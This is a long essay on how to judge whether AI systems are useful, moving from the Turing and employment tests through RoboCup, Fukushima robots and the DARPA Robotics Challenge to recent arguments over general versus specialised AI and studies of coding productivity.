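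LLaMa's 56% is the kind of result Hayes and Ford warned about, because sharper judges might have identified the model. GPT-4.5's 73% is harder to dismiss as a failure to detect a difference, because the judges did detect one but usually mistook the model for the human. How the model won, though, supports the con-artist complaint. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the published study, quotes Bergen's explanation that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge. GPT-4.5 also needed a person to plan the impersonation, since its rate fell to 36% without the persona.

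Two of the lower scores show how little the test has to do with usefulness. Interrogators chose GPT-4o, then a widely used assistant, as the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. That comparison would not help a manager choose office software. The 73% score would be more useful to someone worried about fraud, because scammers need a machine that strangers will mistake for a human.

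### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in early AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can perform acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, home health aide, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and asked in reply what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

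The employment test corrects two faults of the imitation game by giving half the marks to a system that can do half the jobs, and by not rewarding it for pretending to be bad at arithmetic. It also includes physical work, which a typed conversation leaves out. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests running the test with vocational exams, such as those for an American commercial driver's licence. No single person could pass exams for a long list of jobs, as MIRI concedes, so the test holds a system to the standard of a whole workforce.

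The fraction depends on how the examiner counts jobs. If every job title has equal weight, geographers count as much as shop assistants, although far more people work in shops. Nilsson also decided that machines need only be capable of doing a job, whether or not anyone actually automates it, because many of today's jobs will disappear as the making of buggy whips did. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but the score doesn't measure actual use, and a machine could pass even if it cost ten times as much as the worker.

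The larger problem is that useful machines often don't do anybody's job. A kitchen worker scrapes plates, washes them, dries them and puts them away. A dishwashing machine only washes them, by spraying hot water inside a closed box, which no kitchen worker could do. It would fail Nilsson's test for the job of dishwasher, yet millions of households have bought one. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, writes that new technology often transforms a whole process, so measuring human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting whether a system will be useful.

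Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job, as they teach new employees, but his employment test doesn't require them. Twenty-two specialist machines would score the same on his sample of 22 jobs as one machine that had learned them all, so a laboratory could do well on the test without getting any closer to a general-purpose system.

There are still good reasons to compare machines with people. People are the only known example of something that can learn such a wide range of tasks. Hayes and Ford gave the same reason for excusing the first inventors who copied birds. A comparison also helps readers interpret a score. If a program translates 85% of sentences correctly, readers can't judge that figure without knowing how professional translators do. Human judges can also ask follow-up questions. Developers can train a system, deliberately or not, on the answers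 to a fixed list of questions, but they can't know in advance what a judge will ask, which is partly why Jones and Bergen defend live testing by people.

Human exams are riskier tests for machines because, as Davis points out, the people who write them assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can recognize a cow, because every human candidate can. A machine with the same score might be unable to recognize one, and the exam wouldn't reveal it.

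*If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) proposes judging a test by whether it helps researchers make progress. Cohen noticed that critics who thought Turing's test was misguided tended to demand even harder and broader tests. By his standard, a harder test is not better if a team can't use it to tell whether its machine has improved since last month.

### RoboCup and RoboCup Rescue

The RoboCup community has run contests of both kinds for about 25 years. RoboCup began in Japan in 1997 with the goal of building humanoids that can beat the human World Cup winners at football by 2050. The founders allowed much simpler machines at first, with leagues for simulated players, small wheeled robots on a ping-pong table, and larger wheeled robots on a pitch made of nine ping-pong tables. Manuela Veloso, one of the founders, says in Robohub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso* (2026)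 that she proposed the ping-pong table because laboratories anywhere in the world could get one. She later tried to change the goal to robots playing alongside people.

Robot footballers have little practical use, so defenders of the contest point to its by-products. Peter Stone, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin who did his doctoral research on robot football with Veloso, compares RoboCup with the Apollo programme in Engadget's *After 25 years, we still don't see bicycle kicks at the RoboCup*. Landing on the Moon had little practical use in itself, but it led to improvements in breathing apparatus, telemetry and food packaging. His main example from RoboCup is Kiva Systems, whose mobile robots work in warehouses. RoboCup traces Kiva's basic technology to the Small Size League, which started on a ping-pong table. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for more than $700 million.

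Spin-offs could justify almost any difficult goal, so they don't show whether football was a better choice than, say, robot farming. But Kiva is good evidence that a contest with a useless goal can teach useful skills. Robot football and warehouse work pose some of the same problems, since both involve many wheeled robots moving quickly through a shared space without getting in each other's way.

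The rescue contest began as a response to the earthquake that struck Kobe on 17 January 1995 and killed more than 6,000 people. Osuka and Tadokoro (2003), in *Special Issue on Rescue Robots*, called the earthquake a wake-up warning to robotics researchers, who realized that their work had not reached the place where people needed it most. The Japanese government decided to promote research on large urban disasters, and the first Rescue Robot competition took place in 2000.

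The organizers then had to turn "help find survivors" into a task with a score. *RoboCup Rescue Robot and Simulation Leagues* (Akin, Ito and colleagues, 2013) describes a maze that robots search for simulated victims, which move or give off body heat, carbon dioxide or sound. The robots mark the victims' positions on a map they draw as they go. Parts of the floor are "step fields", standard patterns of wooden blocks that imitate rubble. When the organizers introduced random step fields in 2005, no robot could cross them reliably. By 2013 remote-controlled robots did so routinely. The standard patterns made it clear that the robots had improved and the rubble had not become easier.

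Several products of this work have been used outside the contest. A German company put a mapping system from the league into a bomb-disposal robot, and researchers used software from the simulated rescue competition to train incident commanders in Los Angeles. Adam Jacoff, a league co-founder and engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains in Robohub's *RoboCupRescue* (2025) that the league now uses about twenty standard tests based on what emergency workers say they need. Fire services and bomb squads use the same test lanes to choose robots and train operators. Civilian and military organizations have used evaluations with such tests to guide more than $200 million of purchases.

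The scoring also shows how a small rule can steer research. A robot earns one point for each lane crossing under remote control and four for each crossing it makes autonomously, up to ten crossings. A robot that makes three crossings autonomously and seven under remote control gets 19 points, while one that makes all ten under remote control gets ten. Jacoff's reason for the bonus is that radio signals often fail inside concrete buildings, so a robot that can continue alone is more likely to come back. If both kinds of crossing had earned the same points, a sensible team would have relied on a good driver and postponed work on autonomy.

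At the 2024 event in Eindhoven, the league paused so that local bomb technicians could put on their heavy padded suits and do the robots' tasks themselves. Jacoff says this was probably the first time most of the researchers had met anyone who did the job. Robot football has no equivalent group of professionals for its teams to meet.

Kiva's sale price alone was more than three times the value of the purchases that Jacoff's evaluations guided, and the two sums measure different things, so they don't show that Rescue was the better investment. But a rescue team can tell from its score whether it is getting closer to helping someone, while a football team has to wait for an entrepreneur to see another use for its work.

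### The move to humanoid football

RoboCup's organizers are now moving closer to the original goal. *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (RoboCup, July 2025) announced that 2027 would be the last year of international competition for the small-size, middle-size and simulated football leagues. From 2028, all international RoboCup football will be humanoid. RoboCup also ended Rescue Simulation as a separate international league in 2025 and plans to bring humanoids into the home, work and rescue leagues. The RoboCup Small Size League's letter to teams, *Major Updates Regarding the Future of the Small Size League*, says simulation will continue in some form, which is hard to reconcile with the trustees' notice. The committee that wrote the letter had learned of the change only during that year's event. Wheeled teams can still play at regional competitions.

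Veloso's reasons are partly scientific and partly about attention. University teams once had to build their own humanoids, which few could do, but now they can buy them. She also thought the existing leagues had stalled, with the same teams and the same kinds of results. She thought the leagues for rescue, homes and factories had "diluted a little bit the goal of 2050". She has spent 20 years in the Small Size League and says she isn't sure she is happy to see it go.

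The new plan has attracted teams. In *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?*, a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas says that 55 humanoid football teams came to the 2026 competition, which included an eleven-a-side demonstration match. Biswas is a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin who takes part in the trustees' planning. When asked in the same discussion whether humanoids were the most effective shape for getting tasks done, he said no and added that they are rarely the correct solution for an application.

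These two views are consistent if the contest is meant to teach researchers how to combine vision, balance and planning in one body. But the contest will now reward work on that body whether or not it has other uses. The league that led to Kiva, RoboCup's most profitable spin-off, will no longer be part of the international event because its robots have wheels.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and three reactors melted down. Radiation kept people away from much of the site, so a robot that could do a plant worker's job would have been extremely valuable.

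The most urgent task was to get water into the reactors and the pools of spent fuel. Hajime Asama, a Japanese roboticist who surveyed the machines at the site, describes how workers began pouring water into Unit 4 on 22 March with concrete pumps, which are construction trucks with long folding arms. Engineers modified other pumps so that operators could steer the arm wirelessly, using a camera and a light at its tip. In April, two PackBots became the first robots to enter the reactor buildings. These small tracked robots, made by the American company iRobot, had been used by soldiers for bomb disposal.

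Quince, a tracked robot built by Japanese universities, had been through several rounds of testing in the RoboCup Rescue league but still wasn't ready for a nuclear plant. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and Okada, three of the engineers involved, report that the team added equipment for installing a water gauge in a flooded basement while operators from TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, practised in a laboratory. The robot arrived on 20 June, more than three months after the accident. It carried out several important missions inside the buildings until its communications cable snagged in Unit 2. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the robot was stranded on the third floor. The team had chosen a cable because radio was unreliable behind thick concrete, a problem that the rescue league's bonus for autonomy addresses.

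Japan also had the world's most famous humanoid, Honda's ASIMO, which could walk, climb stairs and shake hands with visitors, but nobody sent it into the Fukushima plant. Honda had designed it for tidy indoor floors, and the floors at the plant were wet, dark and covered in debris. A two-legged robot that slips may fall and block the corridor for whatever comes next, while a tracked one usually stays upright. ASIMO also had no protection against radiation. In 2013, however, Honda and a Japanese government laboratory delivered to the plant a tracked survey robot whose long telescopic arm used some of ASIMO's control methods.

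### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched its Robotics Challenge in 2012 in response to the Fukushima nuclear accident. Gill Pratt, who ran the challenge, was interested in the first day of the accident, when workers went in to open vents by hand but turned back because of the radiation. Hydrogen then built up and exploded. A robot that could walk in and turn the valves might have limited the damage, and DARPA wanted to find out how to build one.

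The rules required robots to handle doors, stairs, vehicles and tools made for people, but didn't require them to have a human shape. At the trials in Florida in December 2013, teams had 30 minutes for each of eight separate tasks and could keep their robots attached to power cables and safety ropes. The Japanese company SCHAFT, which Google had just bought, won with 27 points out of 32 and later withdrew from the competition.

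The finals, held in California in June 2015, were much harder. Twenty-three teams each had one hour to complete eight tasks in a single run, for one point each:

1. Drive a small utility vehicle along a course.
2. Get out of it.
3. Open a door and go through.
4. Turn a valve.
5. Cut a hole in a wall with a power tool.
6. Do a surprise task, which changed between the two days.
7. Cross rubble or clear a path through debris.
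8. Climb a flight of stairs.

The robots had no ropes to catch them. The organizers also interrupted the radio link while robots were working indoors, so operators couldn't direct every movement. A team that sent people to pick up its robot lost ten minutes. Each team had a run on both days, and the better one counted.

| Team | Robot | How it moved | Tasks | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, South Korea | DRC-HUBO | Two legs, with wheels to roll on when kneeling | 8 | 44:28 |
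| IHMC, United States | Running Man | Two legs | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue, United States | CHIMP | Tracks on all four limbs | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue, Germany | Momaro | Four legs ending in wheels | 7 | 34:00 |

KAIST won $2 million. Only the top three teams completed every task, and of their robots only Running Man walked throughout. It won second prize for the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, headed by Kenneth Ford. Twenty years earlier, Ford had warned against gluing feathers onto aeroplanes, but his institute's robot was shaped like a man and competed on a course full of objects designed for people.

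The public mostly remembers the falls. Robots toppled over while opening the door, getting out of the vehicle or stepping onto rubble, and a video of the falls spread widely. CHIMP was the only robot that fell and got up again by itself. The falls showed how much a walking robot depends on never making a mistake, which a safety rope had hidden at the trials. Many humanoids now walk far more reliably.

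Still, the contest measured only part of what a nuclear plant needs. A robot had to last an hour, with no radiation. Jacoff says the nuclear clean-up industry needs robots that keep working for 1,000 hours or more to be worth their cost, and operators who won't crash one on the stairs and block the way for the others. A team preparing for the DARPA finals had no reason to work on either.

Engineers at Fukushima kept choosing non-humanoid machines for particular jobs. The manufacturer Mitsubishi Heavy Industries says on its page *Robots to the Rescue* that its 440-kilogram robot MEISTeR arrived in 2014 and could move rubble, vacuum up radioactive dust and cut metal. The company had first developed it after a nuclear accident at Tokaimura in 1999. The company's Super Giraffe could reach eight metres up to change valves. In 2017 a small swimming robot filmed what appeared to be melted fuel in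 Unit 3. In November 2024 TEPCO used a telescopic device resembling a fishing rod to recover the first sample of melted fuel, weighing about 0.7 grams, from Unit 2.

The DARPA contest may still have had the right aim. Engineers on the clean-up have had years to study each room and build a tool for it, but on the first day of an accident nobody knows which valve will matter, and that is when a general machine is most attractive. However, the machine also has to be on site and working when the accident happens, and the DARPA score measured neither.

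### Scoring by use

Most AI researchers never build a robot, and they usually test their programs on collections of data. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, a 2012 conference paper, Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory looked at 152 papers from the previous year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 that reported experiments, only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. More than a third of the 148 used data from a single public archive, which includes measurements of iris flowers and descriptions of mushrooms. Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but not for someone deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat.

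She instead proposed challenges defined by their effects, including $100 million saved through better decisions, a court ruling or law that relied on a machine-learning analysis, and a life saved by a diagnosis or treatment that a system recommended. To meet these goals, researchers have to find out who will use their work. But the goals are poor guides for day-to-day development, because a team can't check after each change to its program whether it has saved a life. It is also hard to tell whether the system caused a result. If a hospital's death rate falls after it installs new software, the cause may be that it also hired more nurses that month.

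In the 2024 position paper *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, David Rolnick and colleagues propose that researchers start with a real task and let the people who deal with it define success. They also argue that such work produces new methods, because real problems have requirements that standard datasets leave out. A program that forecasts electricity supply has to respect the physical limits of the grid, and one that identifies animals in a forest may have to run on a small battery-powered camera. Reviewers often dismiss this work as too narrow, which fits Birhane and colleagues' finding that highly cited papers rarely mention a social need. Milind Tambe, a co-author of the position paper, had earlier helped turn software from RoboCup Rescue into the training system for Los Angeles commanders.

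The main argument against such tests is that they are hard to repeat. A student in any country can check a result on a standard dataset in an afternoon, but the results of a trial in one hospital may not hold in another. Roboticists face the same trade-off between replicable benchmarks and real-world experiments, and Wang and colleagues add that people have already died because robotics algorithms were not adequately evaluated. The rescue league's wooden blocks are a sensible compromise, since any laboratory can build them and emergency workers helped decide what they should represent. *16 Years*, a history of the league, notes that standard tests also let people compare robots in the competition with robots elsewhere.

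Software researchers have begun to base their tests on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives AI agents whole projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as designing a product or building a game. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. This is close to Nilsson's employment test for jobs done on a computer, but it scores finished projects. Testing whole projects led to much lower scores. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them acceptably when the index appeared in October 2025, although other tests had found models close to human performance on separate tasks such as writing and web search. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure doesn't reflect what they can do now.

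The low score was still informative, because a client can't use a building plan with a missing floor, however good the other drawings are. But the evaluators were standing in for clients and didn't have to use the plans they judged. They could tell from the finished files whether a plan looked complete, but not whether anyone would be comfortable in the building.

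## Whether general intelligence is the way to useful systems

Nilsson's employment test doesn't distinguish a single versatile machine from a set of specialized machines, but a buyer would want to know which costs less and works better. Researchers who want to build general intelligence first expect the single machine to be both cheaper and better, and the results of 2026 are their best evidence so far.

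### Paying once for every problem

In 2010, Demis Hassabis sought investors for DeepMind with a plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". McDowell (2026) reports a conversation at Stanford in which Hassabis recalled that the plan confused people, although he meant it. By solving intelligence he meant building AGI, and "everything else" was mainly the big questions in science and medicine. There were too many of these for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help experts with all of them.

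The economic part of this argument fits in a short formula. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, in which a "task" is a whole kind of problem, such as reading X-rays or planning delivery routes. Suppose a specialist system costs *s* to build for each task. A general system costs *G* to build once, plus *a* to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the specialists cost *ns* in total and the general system costs *G + na*, so the general system is cheaper when

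*n > G / (s − a)*

With *G* = 100, *s* = 5 and *a* = 1, the two routes cost the same for 25 tasks, and the general system is cheaper for any more than that. If adapting the general system to a task costs as much as building a specialist, the general system always costs more.

The formula leaves out several things that can change the answer, including the risk of failure and running costs. If the general project has only an even chance of working, and its backers have to build the specialists anyway when it fails, the break-even point doubles to 50 tasks. For running costs, suppose each use of the general system costs 0.003 more than each use of a specialist, and each task comes up 1,000 times. The saving per task then drops from 4 to 1, and the break-even point rises from 25 to 100 tasks. Above about 1,333 uses per task, the general system is never cheaper, so a company with one simple job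 to do millions of times may sensibly buy a machine that does only that job.

Delay and reliability are harder to price. A problem that a specialised system could have solved in two years stays unsolved while engineers work on a general one, and a low price does not make up for missing one tumour in ten. A flaw in a general system can also affect every task at once, whereas separately built specialised systems usually fail independently.

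A hospital or firm that needs a system rarely pays *G*. Investors have already spent that money, so the customer compares the price of a specialist system with the fee for an existing general model plus the cost of adapting it. The formula therefore applies to a society or research funder deciding what to build. For a customer choosing a product today, the general model can be the better buy even if its developer never recovers the investment.

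### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, gave a historical reason to favor generality. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers usually work as though the available computing power were fixed, which makes adding what people know about the subject the obvious way to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more time than a typical project lasts, methods that can use the extra power overtake methods built on human knowledge. He considers the two most important of these general methods to be search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning.

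He offers four cases. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess, and they objected that people don't play that way. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

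Lighthill had seen that adding knowledge helped DENDRAL. Sutton agrees that it always helps in the short term, but he claims that it then stops helping and may even hinder further progress.

Sutton chose cases in which general methods won out, and in all four a researcher could easily tell whether a program had improved. There is no such easy measure of how well a machine cares for an elderly person. Sutton's essay is also about general *methods*, which can produce very narrow systems. The 1997 chess computer used one of the most general techniques in computing but could only play chess. Hassabis, then a student at Cambridge, was more impressed by Kasparov, who could hold his own against the machine and also speak five languages and drive a car.

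Sutton's essay also undermines the idea that a general machine has to think like a person. He concluded that other methods eventually outperform programs modelled on researchers' ideas about their own thinking, and the developers of today's general models mostly followed his advice. They trained large neural networks to predict text and then rewarded good answers, whereas the makers of ACT-R and Soar programmed in theories of human memory and reasoning. The models often sound like people because they learned from human writing, but nobody designed them to reach their answers by the steps a person would take.

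Hassabis studied neuroscience partly to find ideas for algorithms. He says the main scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the networks behind language models, learned language from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects that the people who rate a model's answers during training supply some of the missing contact with reality. Funders who want general ability therefore no longer have to pay for a copy of human thought, and a more capable model may not help psychologists explain how people think.

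### What general models did in 2026

The best evidence for general-first research is that models sold as all-purpose assistants now produce original results in specialist subjects. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Alman and Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years to argue that certain problems have no faster solution. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed grows essentially with the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

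In November Khanna, Putterman and Song posted an algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, and finding an algorithm this fast had been an open problem for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

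In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on a broader sample of problems, 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right at an average cost of less than $3 each, and some answers first marked wrong exposed errors in the human solutions. In the formula, *a* was tiny because nobody had to build a machine specifically for physics.

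These results are strong evidence that one system can do expert work in several fields, but weaker evidence that such a system is useful. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the running time by less than 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. The proof matters because it changes what computer scientists believe is possible, but no company will save money by running the new algorithm. All of these problems also had answers that an expert could check.

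### AlphaFold

DeepMind's own most useful scientific system, AlphaFold, does only one thing, which is predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists know the order of the amino acids for a vast number of proteins, but finding a single shape by experiment could take years. The interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) explains that a computer can't try every fold because an average protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

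AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over several decades with expensive equipment. These covered fewer than one in a thousand known proteins, but they contained enough regularities for the system to predict the shape of a new protein within seconds. Its predictions were accurate to roughly the width of an atom, which is what experimenters need. Over about a year, DeepMind predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put them in a free database. Each prediction includes an estimate of how reliable each part of the shape is, so biologists know where to be careful.

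Hassabis says that three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. One of his favourite examples is work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which studies illnesses that large drug companies neglect because the patients are poor. Its researchers can now start from a predicted protein structure and go straight to looking for a drug. Hassabis also won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work on AlphaFold.

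AlphaFold supports both sides of the debate. DeepMind started the project right after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul and reused its approach of training a network to narrow down an otherwise impossibly large search. That approach had grown out of DeepMind's work on old Atari games, so research on general methods led to a useful product. But the product was what Hassabis calls a "specialized hybrid system", and it worked long before anyone had AGI. It also depended on decades of publicly available laboratory results, which no amount of general intelligence would have made unnecessary at the time.

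Hassabis looks for three features in a problem before attempting it this way: a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximize or minimize. Protein folding has all three, while helping an isolated old man feel less lonely has none, or at least no quantity that anyone has found to maximize.

He is the best-known advocate of solving intelligence first, but he also told the Stanford audience that he would ideally have had researchers build AGI slowly, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory. AGI might have taken ten years longer, but in the meantime researchers would have used parts of the work to make specialized systems like AlphaFold and cure diseases. In his account, the success of chatbots set off a commercial race that made this plan impossible.

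### The new case for specialists

Several papers from 2026 argue that specialized systems should be the aim and not just a stopgap. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but distinguish knowing about a subject from specializing in it. They argue that as computing gets cheaper, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still do better if it doesn't also have to fold laundry.

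Supporters of specialized systems cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is better than the others on every possible problem. Hassabis accepts that any real system must therefore specialize to some extent. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern at all, which nobody wants solved. The problems people care about have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic, and cause and effect, so the theorem doesn't establish how broad a useful system can be.

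A more practical argument concerns negative transfer. When a network trains on several tasks, the tasks may compete for its limited capacity, so that getting better at one makes it worse at another. Training on related tasks can also help, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that some large models send each input to specialized parts of the network, which they count as specialization inside a supposedly general system. Customers may not care about this internal specialization if they can buy a single system. A company may also spend so much on a general model that the share benefiting chemistry, for example, exceeds what the backers of a specialized chemistry model could afford.

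Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat LeCun's argument that errors accumulate in models that write one piece of text at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% for 100 steps and almost zero for 1,000. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, and a model that checks its work can correct them. This year's proofs are hard to explain if errors accumulate as the formula predicts.

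Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by how quickly a system learns new and useful skills. This is closer to the general-first view than it sounds, because a system that can quickly learn any useful task has a very low *a* but still requires *G* to build.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes training many small language models, each an expert in one field, and using a lightweight general model to divide the work among them. Asked to evaluate a new drug, the general model would send the biochemistry to one expert and the legal questions to another, then combine the answers. Only the experts needed for a question would run, so the system would use much less energy, and people could run parts of it on their phones. Companies could also replace one expert without retraining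 the rest.

Each expert would learn from textbooks, research papers and exercises generated from an explicit map of its field, such as a *knowledge graph*, which records facts as links between things. Sutton would see this as adding human knowledge by hand. Belova and colleagues can partly answer him, because the model still has to learn from the training material the map produces. But someone must build and update a map for every field.

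The proposal also requires the front model to choose the right kind of expert for each question and to detect when two experts' answers are inconsistent. This may be the hardest part of solving an unfamiliar problem. One reason for having general practitioners is that a patient with an odd combination of symptoms doesn't know which specialist to see.

Belova and colleagues argue that current models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise concepts and rules. The results in algorithms and physics are consistent with this claim, because those fields are mathematical too, but these results make it difficult to argue that general models merely match patterns.

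*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) considers specialization from the user's side, arguing that what chatbots can do is a poor match for what their users need. It proposes more systems that don't work through conversation, with AI as modular infrastructure inside other tools. A developer could follow that advice and still use a general model. For example, an architect's drawing program might use one to check a plan for missing fire exits, without a chat window. The complaint is therefore more about how companies package general models than about whether to build them.

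### Writing software and releasing it

A system that can do a task may still not benefit anyone much. Programming is a good place to test this because programmers adopted general models early and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't.

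Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to a program, by 40%. Adding assistants that programmers instruct in conversation brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports much smaller gains at later stages, with developers starting 50% more projects and making 30% more releases. The contrast is even sharper in Quartz's (2026) figures for conversational assistants, which show 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases.

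Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Releasing software takes a chain of steps, and people still have to do some of them. The researchers estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can take the place of the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of little use without more of the other. A standard formula from economics shows what 0.25 implies. As an illustration, give AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start:

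*output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If AI effort rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. With unlimited AI effort, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any similar weights, a better coding model adds very little output until someone deals with the human steps.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review new code, wrote more comments on it and sent a larger share back for changes. Part of the time saved in writing code therefore went into checking it.

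Code from an AI system specialised in coding would have to wait for the same reviewers, so these studies aren't evidence for narrow systems. They may even be evidence for general ones. A tool that only writes code can't test the program with customers, explain it to the legal department or write the manual, while a general system might eventually help with all of these. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers think the gains depend on whether AI can ease the load at the later stages. But the most obvious way to shorten the wait is to let the machine approve its own work, which requires people to give it more autonomy as well as more ability.

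Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so better apps might replace worse ones without raising the total. These figures also wouldn't include a stock-keeping program that a shopkeeper has a model write for her own use. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that more products mean more benefit.

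Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform a great deal, but they think the pace of that transformation depends mainly on how fast people and organizations change. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They think most people either assume that a superintelligence will remove this obstacle or treat it as permanent. They would rather ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by accepting some tests done in computer simulations, which is a question that laboratories cannot settle by training a better model.

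Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is consistent with the year's mathematical results, since a proof is either right or wrong, while open-ended research also requires finding a question worth answering. Hassabis thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

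Specialized systems can also fail when they move from the laboratory to users. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool that the health-records company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had a single, clearly defined medical purpose, which an application-first funder would have gladly supported, but it missed two thirds of the cases.

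### Six traps in aiming at AGI

AGI could be a bad goal for a whole field even if general models are useful. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* makes this case by describing six traps that it argues exist throughout AI research but get worse when researchers aim at AGI. The paper predates the results of 2026, but most of its argument doesn't depend on what models can do.

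The *illusion of consensus* arises when people use the same word for different goals and so don't notice they disagree. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of "AI", a wider term that covers protein folding, chess, translation, matching photographs of faces and chatbots. Grouping them suggests that one technology does all of these things, so AlphaFold's success can make a chatbot look like a better investment. The best reply is that vague terms can still organize useful work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves note that "privacy" and "fairness" are contested, and that arguing about them has been productive. They also credit Morris and colleagues with separating the disagreements over AGI instead of hiding them.

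Vague goals can also lead to what the paper calls *supercharging bad science*. It cites researchers who described a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this had much to do with human imagination. An experiment that could support almost any conclusion doesn't test anything. But a researcher with a vague goal can still do a precise experiment, such as testing whether an algorithm for connecting a network works, even if the larger aim is to build AGI.

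Researchers are *presuming value-neutrality* when they treat a social choice as a technical one. For instance, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence sounds objective but doesn't account for which goals are worth achieving. Defenders can answer that a measure, like a thermometer, can be useful without reflecting everything people value. They can add that usefulness is no more neutral than intelligence, since the officials in Wuhan who wanted machines to help supervise the public were also seeking useful machines.

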